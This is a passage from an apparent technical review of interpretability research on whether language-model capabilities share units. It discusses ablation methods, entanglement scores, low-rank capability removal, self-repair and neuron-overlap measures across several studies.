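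Even when training allowed the masks for one fact to share units across formats, their average Jaccard index was only 0.05 for neurons and 0.006 for heads. Random sets of neurons from the same layers had a Jaccard index of 0.004, so the masks shared some neurons beyond chance, but very few.

Elhelo and colleagues argue that the ablations rule out a single store of facts with a separate reader for each format. The ablations did not affect the same fact across all formats, as damage to the store would, or every fact in one format, as damage to a reader would.

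The measurements relied on reworded questions and on facts left out of mask training, so the masks are unlikely to have merely fitted the training prompts. But the specificity term in the training would have steered the masks away from a shared store even if one existed.

Other evidence from the same study does not depend on the masks. Elhelo and colleagues followed OLMo-3-7B through 105 stages of training. If there were a single store, a model that had learned a fact in one format should be able to give it in any other format it had mastered. In 47.9% of 1,031 cases, the model could not do this when it should first have become possible.

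Collateral loss also depended on whether the model reasoned before answering. For questions about which country a landmark is in, ablating the most harmful set of units from another format lowered Gemma-2-9B's accuracy by at most 8% when it answered directly, but by 11% to 31% when it first wrote out its reasoning. Reasoning also recovered much of the accuracy that direct answers lost when the researchers ablated the tested format's own units. This is probably because the model uses units from several formats while it reasons. A table built from direct answers alone would therefore understate how much these formats depend on one another's units.

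### The entanglement score

Elhelo and colleagues summarize each row of their ablation table in one number. For a fact f and a format t, the entanglement score is:

Ent(f, t) = [(1 − target drop) + collateral change on other facts + collateral change on other formats] / 3

The target drop is the share of accuracy lost on the fact in its own format. The other two terms are averages, one over other facts in the same format and the other over the same fact in other formats. In both, any change in accuracy counts as collateral, even an improvement. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so a score of 0 means the fact was completely removed with no side effects.

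All three terms use accuracy adjusted for guessing. If a is the accuracy and c is the accuracy expected from chance, the adjusted accuracy is a′ = (a − c)/(1 − c). For questions with four options, c is 0.25, so a fall in accuracy from 100% to 40% lowers the adjusted accuracy from 1 to (0.40 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.2, a target drop of 0.8.

Three made-up ablations illustrate the score:

| Ablation | Target drop | Other facts | Other formats | Ent |
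|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly successful | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.10 | (0.2 + 0.05 + 0.10)/3 = 0.12 |
| Mostly failed | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | (0.8 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.27 |
| Destroys everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | (0 + 1 + 1)/3 = 0.67 |

The failed ablation scores more than twice as high as the successful one, although it causes no collateral loss. An ablation that changed nothing would score 0.33.

Counting failure as entanglement makes sense because the training penalizes side effects. When a fact shares units with others, the mask may leave some of those units alone and remove the fact only partly. But poor training or backup units elsewhere in the network can also cause partial removal, and the score is the same in each case.

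Across 15 combinations of model and dataset, the average score was 0.21 for discrimination formats, in which the model judges or chooses among given answers, and 0.11 for generation formats, in which it produces the answer itself. By format, the averages were:

| Format | Ent |
|---|---|
| Judge a statement true or false | 0.25 |
| Pick the wrong answer out of two | 0.24 |
| Choose the right answer out of four | 0.15 |
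| Fill in a blank | 0.13 |
| Answer an open question | 0.12 |
| Answer a two-step question | 0.09 |

The scores alone cannot establish Elhelo and colleagues' conclusion that discrimination formats are more entangled, because even the highest score for any model, dataset and format was 0.32, below the score of an ablation with no effect. The difference between formats could come mostly from incomplete removal. Consistent with this, the format that asks for the wrong answer typically had the smallest losses on its own facts.

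The adjustment for guessing creates another problem for formats with two options. The formula for the target drop compares the absolute values of the adjusted accuracy before and after ablation:

target drop = (|a′ before| − |a′ after|) / |a′ before|

If accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, the adjusted accuracy falls from 1 to 0 and the target drop is 1. If accuracy falls to 0%, the adjusted accuracy becomes −1, but its absolute value is still 1, so the target drop is 0. An ablation that makes the model consistently wrong therefore counts as a failure. This scoring rule may have raised the scores of the two formats at the top of the table.

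The researchers also trained masks for separate pairs of formats and again found higher scores for discrimination formats, but that version of the score also includes the target term. Reporting the three terms separately would show whether the difference comes from collateral loss or from failed removal.

### Removing a capability with five attention heads

A capability can use many units that other tasks need and still be easy to disable. Bair and colleagues selected five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B for their effect on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and ablated them. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 40.6 percentage points, while the average score on four general tests of knowledge, reading and common sense fell by 1.0 point. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the corresponding losses were 60.5 points and 1.0 point.

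Ablating the same five heads lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points, so they matter beyond word problems. Two of the heads accounted for most of the damage, and ablating only those two lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 35%. Earlier research had found that one of the two tends to attend to the first number in a calculation and the other to the second. Results for other capabilities were less uniform. Ablating five heads for writing code lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on a coding test by only 11.7 points, compared with 49.0 for Qwen-2.5-3B.

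These results may differ from the tiny specificity gaps for heads and MLP blocks because the two studies ablated very different sets. Li and Subramani removed up to about a tenth of all heads and blocks, including many MLP blocks. When they limited their sets to the top 1% for each input, the sets for addition were also specific in most models. Bair and colleagues removed a handful of heads and left every MLP block intact.

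Bair and colleagues also excluded what they call universal heads, which several tasks depend on. Ablating one such head in Llama-3.1-8B lowered average accuracy by 81.3 points on maths, 63.4 on code and 37.9 on the general tests. Because maths depends on these heads too, the small collateral loss from ablating the other heads understates how entangled maths is, although excluding universal heads is sensible when the aim is to disable only maths.

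The five heads are necessary for maths but not sufficient. The model performed poorly when the researchers kept the heads specific to a task and ablated most of the others. The experiment therefore shows that maths depends on a few heads that matter little for the general tests, but it does not show that the whole capability is separate.

### Removing a capability with a low-rank change

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, change the model's weights slightly instead of ablating whole units. They add to each weight matrix W the product of two thin matrices:

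new W = W + (α/r)BA

Here α is a fixed scaling factor, and r, the rank, is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. The method, also called SCALPEL, uses a rank of 2, which limits the change in each matrix to two directions. Each direction can involve many neurons. For a matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, A and B would have only 8,000 numbers in total, compared with 4 million weights in the matrix itself.

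Training adjusts A and B to close the gap between the log-probabilities the model assigns to the right answer and a wrong one. Other terms in the loss keep the change small and limit its effect on ordinary text. Fu and colleagues removed five capabilities from Llama-3.2-1B in this way and tested each modified model on 24 tasks, including reasoning, translation and reading comprehension. Accuracy on the targeted capabilities fell by between 0.20 and 0.43, on a scale from 0 to 1. Average accuracy on the 24 tasks was between 0.47 and 0.50, compared with 0.50 for the original model.

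The comparison with cruder methods is clearest for the Mary and John task:

| Intervention | Target accuracy drop | Average accuracy on 24 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| Noise in parts found by attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Noise in parts found by causal tracing, a related method | 0.38 | 0.04 |
| SCALPEL | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The same capability in the same network appears deeply entangled with everything else the model does when the intervention is noise, but almost separate when it is a low-rank change. High collateral loss from one kind of intervention is therefore not enough to show that a capability is inseparable.

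Low collateral loss under SCALPEL is also limited evidence of separation. An average over 24 tasks can hide serious damage to one of them, since a loss of 0.24 on a single task would lower the average by only 0.01. The removals were partial, and the training directly targeted the probability comparison that the researchers used to measure success. The model may have lost its preference for the right answer while keeping most of the computation that produces that answer.

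Fu and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that capabilities occupy only a few directions in the weights. Their test of different ranks gives mixed support for this interpretation. On moral reasoning, a rank-1 change lowered accuracy by 0.44 and a rank-2 change by only 0.28, while on common sense the drops were 0.03 and 0.21. Any rank-1 change is also possible at rank 2, so the smaller drop on moral reasoning must come from the training. The amount removed, like the collateral loss, depends partly on how well training finds a suitable change.

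## Why ablation can overstate or understate entanglement

Collateral loss indicates shared computation only if the other tasks fail because they needed what the ablated units compute. They can also fail because the ablation put the network into a state that never occurs in normal use, which makes capabilities look more entangled than they are. Capabilities look less entangled than they are when other units compensate for the ablated ones, or when the tests don't detect the damage.

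### The replacement value

Ablating a unit means replacing its activation with some other value. Suppose a neuron's activation always lies between 4 and 6. Later layers have adapted to receiving about 5 from it, so they may depend on that constant as well as on the variation between inputs. Setting the activation to zero removes both. The network can then fail even on a task that doesn't use the variation, and the experimenter will count the neuron as shared.

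Li and Subramani define four common choices, and each can err in its own way:

| Ablation | Replacement value | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Too much damage if 0 is far from the unit's normal range |
| Mean | The unit's average over a set of reference inputs | Unusual combinations of activations |
| Resample | The unit's activation on another input | Misses any work the unit does on both inputs |
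| Optimal | The constant that minimizes the model's loss | Gives only the least damage that a constant can do |

In their own experiments, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97 for heads and MLP blocks. The correlation was lower for neurons, at 0.86 for the EAP-IG sets and 0.80 for the RelP sets, so the choice between zero and mean ablation matters more for them.

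Ahmad and colleagues place these methods on a single scale, which they call the dose. Their models judge statements true or false, and each statement has a partner with the opposite answer and the same wording apart from one detail. If m is the midpoint of a unit's activations on the two statements, Δ is its activation on the partner minus its activation on the current statement, and v is the replacement value, then:

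dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

A dose of 1 leaves the unit's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the unit the activation it has on the partner.

A hypothetical neuron has an activation of 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so m is 2. On the true statement, Δ is −2 and zeroing the neuron gives a dose of −2, which pushes the model towards "false" twice as hard as a full swap would. On the false statement, Δ is 2 and the dose is +2, so zeroing strengthens the evidence for the right answer. Zeroing therefore hurts one answer and helps the other without removing the signal from either.

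Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but pairs of statements with a small Δ can still receive a large dose. An experimenter can guard against this by trying several replacement values and checking whether the collateral loss stays about the same.

### Units that every task needs

The units selected for addition often include some that any task requires, like unit u1 in the toy network and the universal heads that Bair and colleagues excluded. Ablating these units does harm other tasks, but that is weak evidence that addition shares a method with translation. Measuring collateral loss with and without the common units in the ablated set shows how much of the loss comes from them.

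In extreme cases, a handful of neurons can account for nearly all the loss. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for such neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. They added noise to an input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. They then zeroed them in that order until the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose at least tenfold.

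In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing seven neurons raised it from 5.4 to 3.9 million. A model that assigned equal probability to 250,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 250,000, so both models did far worse than random guessing after the neurons were zeroed. The critical neurons were mostly in the last step of MLP blocks, which writes to the residual stream.

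*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that models that describe images can collapse in the same way. For each of ten kinds of object, ablating five neurons was enough to make LLaVA-1.5-7b produce nothing but end-of-text markers. Collapsing InstructBLIP took between 1,200 neurons for cars and 10,600 for trains.

These numbers may overstate how many neurons must be ablated to cause a collapse, because they count every neuron the researchers ablated as they worked down a ranking, including any that weren't needed. Lu and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone in LLaVA and by activation times gradient in InstructBLIP, so part of the difference between the models may come from the different ranking methods.

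Comparing a task's units with random ones does not correct for this problem. Suppose a network has 230,000 neurons and collapses if it loses three particular ones. A random set of 2,000 neurons has less than a one in a million chance of containing all three. But a localization method that selects 2,000 neurons for their effect on the output could easily include all three, and every task would then appear to depend on the selected set.

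Han and colleagues found only tiny losses in other domains, so not every large set has this flaw. An experimenter can check for it by using ordinary text to locate the critical neurons, excluding them from every task's set, and reporting perplexity alongside the task scores.

### The first token

An attention head's weights always sum to 1, so a head with no relevant token to attend to must still place its weight somewhere. Many heads place it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. A few activations at that token are extremely large and act as a fixed bias for later computation. An ablation applied to every token also changes the first token, so it may disturb heads unrelated to the target.

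Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the damage from this disturbance while studying how a model's answer to one question affects its next. For example, a model's answer to whether chess is a sport shifts its answer to whether chess is physically demanding. Armstrong found a direction in the activations that carries this influence, and removed that direction by setting the activation along it to its average.

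The removal left at most 14% of the influence in 19 instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow instructions), whether or not the first token was spared. The side effects were very different. The table gives perplexity after the ablation as a multiple of its original value, for the four models with the largest increases:

| Model | Every token ablated | First token spared |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B | 15.4 | 1.10 |
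| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.86 | 1.003 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.81 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.44 | 1.013 |

Gemma-2-27B also lost 23 percentage points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 1.7 points when Armstrong left the first token out of the ablation. Most of the apparent entanglement in these models came from ablating that one token. In the other 15 models, perplexity rose by 15% or less even when the ablation included the first token.

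Armstrong removed a direction rather than a set of units, so the effect may be larger or smaller for heads or neurons. An experimenter can easily check this by repeating the ablation without ablating the first token. Leaving every position with unusually large activations unablated worked less well, and Gemma-2-27B still had 2.6 times its original perplexity.

### Later layers that compensate

After an ablation, later units can partly restore the answer. McGrath and colleagues described one example of this self-repair, the Hydra effect, in 2023. Self-repair can hide damage to the target capability and to other tasks, so capabilities that rely on the same units may appear independent.

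According to Ahmad and colleagues, Rushing and Nanda concluded in 2024 that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They traced part of it to normalization, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the stream by 10%, normalization makes everything that remains about 11% larger. They traced another part to late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when that head is removed.

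Normalization played a smaller role in more recent experiments. It explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. When Gong and colleagues held normalization in GPT-2 small at its values from the undamaged model, the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance.

There is also more evidence that compensation does not begin with the ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that layers correct one another several times on nearly every token in an undamaged network. Ahmad and colleagues measured how much a later unit contributes to the right verdict at different doses of an earlier unit's signal. Within the normal range of activations, the relationship was close to a straight line:

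contribution = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is what the later unit contributes when the earlier unit carries no signal, and γ is how much that contribution changes per unit of dose. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the later unit contributes −2 at the normal dose of 1, so it works against the right answer. It contributes +1 at a dose of 0 and +4 at a dose of −1. An experimenter who saw only the ablated network might conclude that the later unit had begun to compensate for the ablation, although it followed the same rule throughout.

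Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later units in four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The slope was reliably negative for 52 of them and reliably positive for 16. Units with a positive slope contribute less when the earlier signal weakens, so they add to the damage instead of hiding it. They chose units that write words related to truth and falsity, so the balance could be different among other units.

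One way to measure the hidden damage is to ablate the target units while holding later units at their values in the intact network. Gong and colleagues did this for the sentence about Mary and John. Ablating the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by 0.28. Freezing the eight backup heads as well lowered it by another 0.57, so the total loss was about three times the loss from ablation alone.

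Compensation may also depend on where the ablated units are. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studied models that make predictions from tables of data. Removing a layer often lowered performance, which then recovered in later layers, but TabPFN(2.5) typically did not recover from losing early layers. If language models behave the same way, ablation will understate the importance of late units more than that of early ones.

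### Duplicate units

Freezing works only if the experimenter knows which units compensate. A duplicate such as u4 in the toy network is hard to find because ablating it has no effect while u2 works. Gong and colleagues look for duplicates by measuring each unit twice:

growth = effect of ablating the unit after removing the main units − effect of ablating it in the intact network

Ablating u4 has no effect on addition while u2 is intact, but makes addition fail completely once u2 has been ablated. Ablating an irrelevant unit has no effect in either case.

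In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact network. As a control, the researchers removed other groups of three heads whose removal did about as much damage as removing the main ones. The score then ranked the known backups higher only 40% of the time, so it depended on which heads were missing and not only on the amount of damage.

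The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied case. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the score's average rank correlation with the amount of repair was only 0.12. The experimenter must also know in advance which units are the main ones.

After finding the duplicates, an experimenter can ablate them along with the main units and measure collateral loss again, but this does not necessarily reveal more entanglement. Gong and colleagues measured how much ablation changed predictions on unrelated text using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if predictions are unchanged. The divergence was 0.14 when they ablated the main heads and the eight heads their method selected, and 0.24 when they ablated the main heads and eight random ones.

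### Tests that miss the damage

Accuracy can hide a large loss when the intact model scores near the maximum. Qin and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B for the capital of France. The model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with one critical neuron zeroed and 0.46 with two. "Paris" was still the most likely answer, so accuracy would have stayed at 100%. Zeroing a third neuron lowered the probability to 0.000005.

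A low starting score can also hide lost ability. Before any ablation, the Gemma 2 2B Instruct model that Li and Subramani tested answered 57% of true-or-false logic questions correctly, and guessing would give 50%. It could lose all of its logical ability and drop only 7 points. Accuracy can fall below 50% because the researchers count the model's most likely token as its answer, whatever that token is. A model that stops producing "true" or "false" scores zero, but this may reflect a failure to follow the answer format.

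Tasks can also look more entangled than they really are if ablation reduces accuracy to zero. If ablating a task's own units and ablating another task's units each reduce its accuracy to zero, the specificity gap is zero, even if one ablation did far more damage. Probabilities, or the difference between the scores for right and wrong answers, show changes that accuracy misses. Smaller ablations also help by keeping results away from both ends of the scale.

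Ablation can understate entanglement if the damage falls on a task that nobody tests, however sensitive the scores are on other tasks. When Armstrong's ablation spared the first token, it raised Qwen3-4B's perplexity by only 1.3% and left its MMLU score slightly higher, so these two measures showed almost no collateral loss. But the ablation flipped 34% of the model's answers to single yes/no questions, and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's. The ablated direction evidently also carried part of each model's general tendency to say yes or no.

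### Letting the model reason

Collateral loss also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers, as Elhelo and colleagues found. The units stayed ablated while the model wrote up to 200 tokens of reasoning. For Gemma-2-9B on the countries of landmarks, the losses of accuracy were:

| Units ablated | Direct answer | Answer after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The tested format's own | 20% to 72% | 12% to 30% |
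| The most harmful other format's | at most 8% | 11% to 31% |

When the model answers directly, the formats look largely separate, because each depends far more on its own units than on any other format's. When the model reasons first, the ranges for a format's own units and for other formats' units are almost the same. Other models and datasets showed a similar pattern.

Elhelo and colleagues conclude that reasoning draws on the units of several formats. If so, a model that cannot answer a multiple-choice question directly might first write out the country's name, using the units for open questions, and then pick the matching option. This would explain why reasoning makes up for the loss of a format's own units and why it is harmed more by the loss of other formats' units.

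Another possibility is that a longer answer gives the ablation more chances to cause a mistake. The researchers also chose the most harmful other format separately for each fact and condition, so the values in the second row of the table are larger than averages over formats would be. Ablating the same number of random units while the model reasons would help separate these explanations.

On either explanation, if a developer removes a fact from one format, the model may still be able to derive it by reasoning.

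### Sets found by optimization

Elhelo and colleagues found separate units for each format through a search that rewarded separation. With 300,000 units to choose from, there are about 10³⁹⁰ possible sets of 100. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, training used only about 110 question wordings per mask, not counting reordered answer options. With so many possible sets and so few wordings, the search might find a set whose ablation removes almost any chosen group of answers and spares the rest, even if the network has no separate machinery for them, and the result would then understate entanglement.

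The masks also worked on new wordings and facts, which is evidence against simple memorization of the training questions. The units passed the sufficiency test too, restoring 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy on official languages in OLMo-2-7B. But a set of units found for an arbitrary target might pass the same tests.

A fair control would use the same loss to train a mask on a meaningless target, such as the capital of France only in questions with an even number of words. Nobody would expect a network to store the capital separately for those questions. If the search could isolate this target on new wordings as cleanly as it isolates a real format, its success with real formats would be weak evidence that the network keeps them apart. If the search failed, the original result would be more convincing. Elhelo and colleagues do not report such a control.

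The same concern applies to SCALPEL, which also trains its changes to limit side effects. It applies less to the five attention heads that Bair and colleagues selected for maths. They chose from 1,024 heads, giving about nine trillion possible sets of five. Their regression estimates one effect per head rather than adjusting a whole set to spare other tasks.

Behavioural evidence avoids the problem because it doesn't require a search for units. If every question format drew on a single store of facts, Elhelo and colleagues would expect the log-probability that OLMo-3-7B gives to a right answer to be the sum of one term for the fact and another for the format. They tested this and found that the combination of fact and format accounted for a further 23% of the variance. Access to a fact therefore depends on the format of the question, though this test cannot identify the units responsible.

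## Overlap of neurons and features between tasks

An overlap score compares the units selected for two tasks without ablating any of them. It therefore avoids the side effects that complicate collateral loss, but it depends on which units the localization method picked and on the formula used to calculate the overlap.

### Scoring the overlap of two sets

The Jaccard index is low whenever two sets differ greatly in size. If a set of 10 units lies entirely inside a set of 100, the index is only 0.1.

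The overlap coefficient, or intersection over minimum, divides the number of shared units by the size of the smaller set rather than the union, so it would be 1 in this case:

O(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / min(|A|, |B|)

The directed share divides by the size of whichever set the experimenter is asking about:

share of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

This score is the most useful for predicting collateral loss because it is the fraction of A's units that ablating B's units would remove.

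All three scores treat every selected unit as equally important. A weighted overlap also uses the attribution scores. One simple version scales each task's scores so that they add up to 1, then takes the smaller of the two values for each unit and adds these up:

W(A, B) = min(a₁, b₁) + min(a₂, b₂) + …

Here a₁ and b₁ are unit 1's shares of the total attribution for tasks A and B.

Suppose A has 4 units and B has 12, with 3 in common. Each shared unit has 10% of A's attribution and 20% of B's, and A's fourth unit has the remaining 70% of A's. The scores disagree widely:

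| Score | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard index | 3/13 | 0.23 |
| Overlap coefficient | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Share of A in B | 3/4 | 0.75 |
| Share of B in A | 3/12 | 0.25 |
| Weighted overlap | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 | 0.30 |

Ablating B's units would remove three of A's four units but leave the most important one. Only the weighted score reflects this, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the attribution scores used to compute it.

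Real sets can differ in size just as much. In Gemma 2 2B, Li and Subramani selected 173 neurons for the hard science questions and 460 for the easy ones. The Jaccard index for these two tasks was at least 0.35 in every model. With sets of these sizes, the highest possible index is 173/460, or 0.38, and an index of 0.35 means that about 95% of the neurons for the hard questions are also in the set for the easy ones.

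When two sets are the same size, the overlap coefficient and both directed shares have the same value, s. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the conversion to the Jaccard index as J = s/(2 − s). Two sets of 1,000 units with 230 in common have an s of 0.23 but a Jaccard index of 0.13, so a reader who compares s for one network with the Jaccard index for another could easily mistake a difference between the measures for a difference between the networks.

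### Attention heads reused for a second task

Early evidence that language models reuse units came from attention heads. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, completing the sentence about Mary and John and answering questions about coloured objects. A prompt for the second task might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask for the colour of the pencil.

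The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 heads that mattered for either, a Jaccard index of 78%. The overlap is higher as a share of each task's own heads, at 25 of 29 for the names and 25 of 28 for the colours.

In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy the answer from the prompt. The tasks differ mainly in what happens between these steps. In the names task, inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colours task, a different group of heads steers the mover heads towards the object in the question.

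GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Merullo and colleagues then made four heads from the names circuit, including the inhibition heads, behave on the colour questions as they do on the names. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the mover heads attended less to wrong answers, as the account of the names circuit predicted. This intervention is better evidence of a shared method than the 78% overlap, because it tests whether the shared heads respond in the same way on both tasks.

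Circuits for less similar tasks overlapped less with the colour circuit. It shared only 4 of the 18 parts in the circuit for predicting a year later than a given one, and 4 of the 16 in the circuit for naming capital cities.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) compared the circuits for ten string-editing tasks in a small transformer they had trained on those tasks. They used a trained mask to select the individual activations in each circuit. Most pairs of circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.20 and 0.30, but the circuit for plain copying, the smallest of the ten, lay largely inside the others. The circuits for some harder tasks, such as repeating the string, could also copy, while the copying circuit performed poorly on every other task. A symmetric score such as the Jaccard index cannot show which of two circuits contains the other.

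### Forty-six tasks in six models

Han and colleagues carried out a much larger comparison, using neurons, to find out whether language models separate the same abilities that the human brain does. They grouped their 46 tasks into four domains according to the brain network they expected to support each one. The formal reasoning tasks cover arithmetic, logic and computer code. The physical reasoning tasks involve judgments such as whether an object floats, and the social reasoning tasks involve working out what someone feels, believes or wants.

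The six models have 24 to 123 billion weights and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each task, the researchers used only question pairs where the model answered both versions correctly. Each task's set is the 0.1% of neurons ranked highest by attribution patching, so all the sets within a model are the same size.

The average Jaccard index was 12.9% for tasks within a domain and 3.0% for tasks across domains, which means that two tasks shared about 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively. In Qwen2.5-32B, where each task's set contains 1,769 neurons, two tasks typically shared about 390 neurons within a domain and 90 across domains.

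The researchers also chose to sort the tasks into four clusters, which they formed from the overlap alone, without using the domain labels. The clusters matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

They then tested the neurons by ablation. While the model worked on one task, they took the neurons selected for another task and gave them the activations they would have had on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they did not. The results varied considerably by domain:

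| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning dominates the averages because about two-thirds of the within-domain pairs consist of formal tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average loss within a domain would be 19.1 points. For social reasoning, the difference between the two kinds of loss was not statistically significant.

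The size of the losses also depends on the kind of ablation. Swapping in activations from the alternative question pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes information. In Qwen2.5-32B, switching to mean ablation reduced the loss within formal reasoning from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 points to 1.8. Losses across domains were still smaller, at 0.6 points for both, but the model could evidently do most of these tasks without the neurons.

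### Whether similar wording explains the result

Tasks in the same domain share more than the reasoning they require. Physical reasoning questions mention objects and materials, and social reasoning questions mention people and feelings. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same template, with two worked examples before the question. The overlap could therefore come from neurons that respond to topic or format.

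The paired questions partly solve this problem, because attribution patching assigns zero attribution to neurons that only recognize the template. It can still select neurons that respond to the changed words, even if they play no part in reasoning.

Han and colleagues offer two further answers. One is a comparison with GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a question right 77% of the time in language and only 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.67 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the larger models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.57, and GPT-2 showed no clear separation between the three kinds of reasoning. The researchers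 argue that if vocabulary alone could separate these domains, it should have done so in GPT-2, which represents the meanings of physical and social words.

This comparison shows that the procedure doesn't produce four groups in every model. It is weaker evidence against vocabulary as the cause of the groups, because GPT-2 differs from the other models in more than its reasoning. It has about 200 to 1,000 times fewer weights, so it probably represents words less well too. It also barely distinguishes the two versions of a reasoning question, so attribution patching has little difference to trace. Its neuron rankings for these tasks may therefore be mostly noise, which would hide groups whether they came from vocabulary or reasoning.

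Han and colleagues also controlled for wording directly. They measured the similarity of the tasks' prompts in four ways, from counts of shared words to sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent the meaning of a whole sentence. Of the four measures, sentence embeddings produced the clusters that best matched the domains, but their adjusted Rand index was 0.39, half the value for neuron overlap. The researchers then fitted a regression that predicted neuron overlap from prompt similarity and from whether two tasks shared a domain. Sharing a domain always predicted more overlap, but its coefficient was only 0.14 with sentence embeddings, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three measures. A better measure of meaning might reduce it further.

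This control covers the prompts but not the answers. Attribution patching scores a neuron by its effect on the choice between two answers, so it gives higher scores to neurons that promote particular kinds of words. The answers are numbers in arithmetic tasks and emotions in several social tasks. Two tasks could therefore share neurons that produce similar answers even if the model computed those answers differently. In a follow-up with artificial sentences, Li and Li found that changing the answer words replaced about 85% of the selected neurons, but they caution that their figures for these sentences do not carry over to real tasks.

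Li and Li also measured overlap in an untrained model with 410 million weights. They compared two nearly identical grammar tasks. One was choosing between "boy" and "boys" after "that" or "those", and the other was making the same choice for irregular nouns such as "axis" and "axes". The tasks shared 15% of their top neurons, compared with the 1% expected by chance. An untrained network has learned no grammar, so this overlap must come from the similarity of the inputs and answers and from the structure of the network.

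However, four physical reasoning tasks that this model never learned overlapped about as much with tasks from other domains as with one another. This supports Han and colleagues' view that the groups depend on ability. The evidence comes from two training runs of one small model, and the researchers list several unresolved problems with their measurements.

Similar wording in the prompts is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result, but similar answers might explain a good part of it. A direct test would vary the topic and the reasoning separately. For example, the same short story could be followed by either an arithmetic question or a question about someone's feelings, both with yes-or-no answers.

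### Why larger units overlap more

Two tasks can share a large unit while sharing few of its parts, so Merullo and colleagues' 78% and Han and colleagues' 3.0% to 12.9% don't necessarily conflict. Suppose an MLP block has 10,000 neurons and two tasks each use 100 of them, with 5 in common. The Jaccard index is 1 if the units are blocks, since both tasks use the same block, but 5/195, or about 0.03, if the units are neurons.

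The neurons for Han and colleagues' four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, so an experimenter who compared whole layers would probably conclude that the domains share nearly everything.

Li and Subramani found much higher overlap for heads and MLP blocks than for neurons in the same models and tasks, and this difference persisted when they changed the cut-offs for selecting units. Under EAP-IG, each model's average Jaccard index over all pairs of tasks never exceeded 0.12 for neurons, while for heads and blocks it stayed between 0.36 and 0.80 unless the sets were very small. Part of the difference is due to chance, since sets drawn from a few hundred units overlap by accident more than sets drawn from hundreds of thousands.

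Overlap depends on the type of unit as well as its size. *RACE* (2026) selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer separately for three tasks, which were reasoning, writing code and predicting ordinary text. Of the MLP neurons selected for at least one task, 8.5% were selected for all three. For units inside the attention layers, which the paper also calls neurons, the figure was 26.4%.

Circuits can also consist of connections between units. Two tasks share a connection only if they share the units at both ends and the link between them, so connections tend to overlap less than units do. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) compared the connections for tasks about the form of language, such as verb agreement, with those for tasks that put language to use, such as naming a capital city. The two groups shared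 few connections, but the tasks about form overlapped no more with one another than with the other group. Han and colleagues, by contrast, found ten times as much overlap within language as between language and other domains. The studies used different tasks and selection rules, so the size of the components compared may explain only part of the difference.

The right unit for measuring overlap depends on what someone plans to change in the network. Someone who plans to delete whole attention heads needs to know how many heads two tasks share, even if the tasks use those heads differently. Low overlap between neurons would give that person false reassurance.

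### Shared units with different methods

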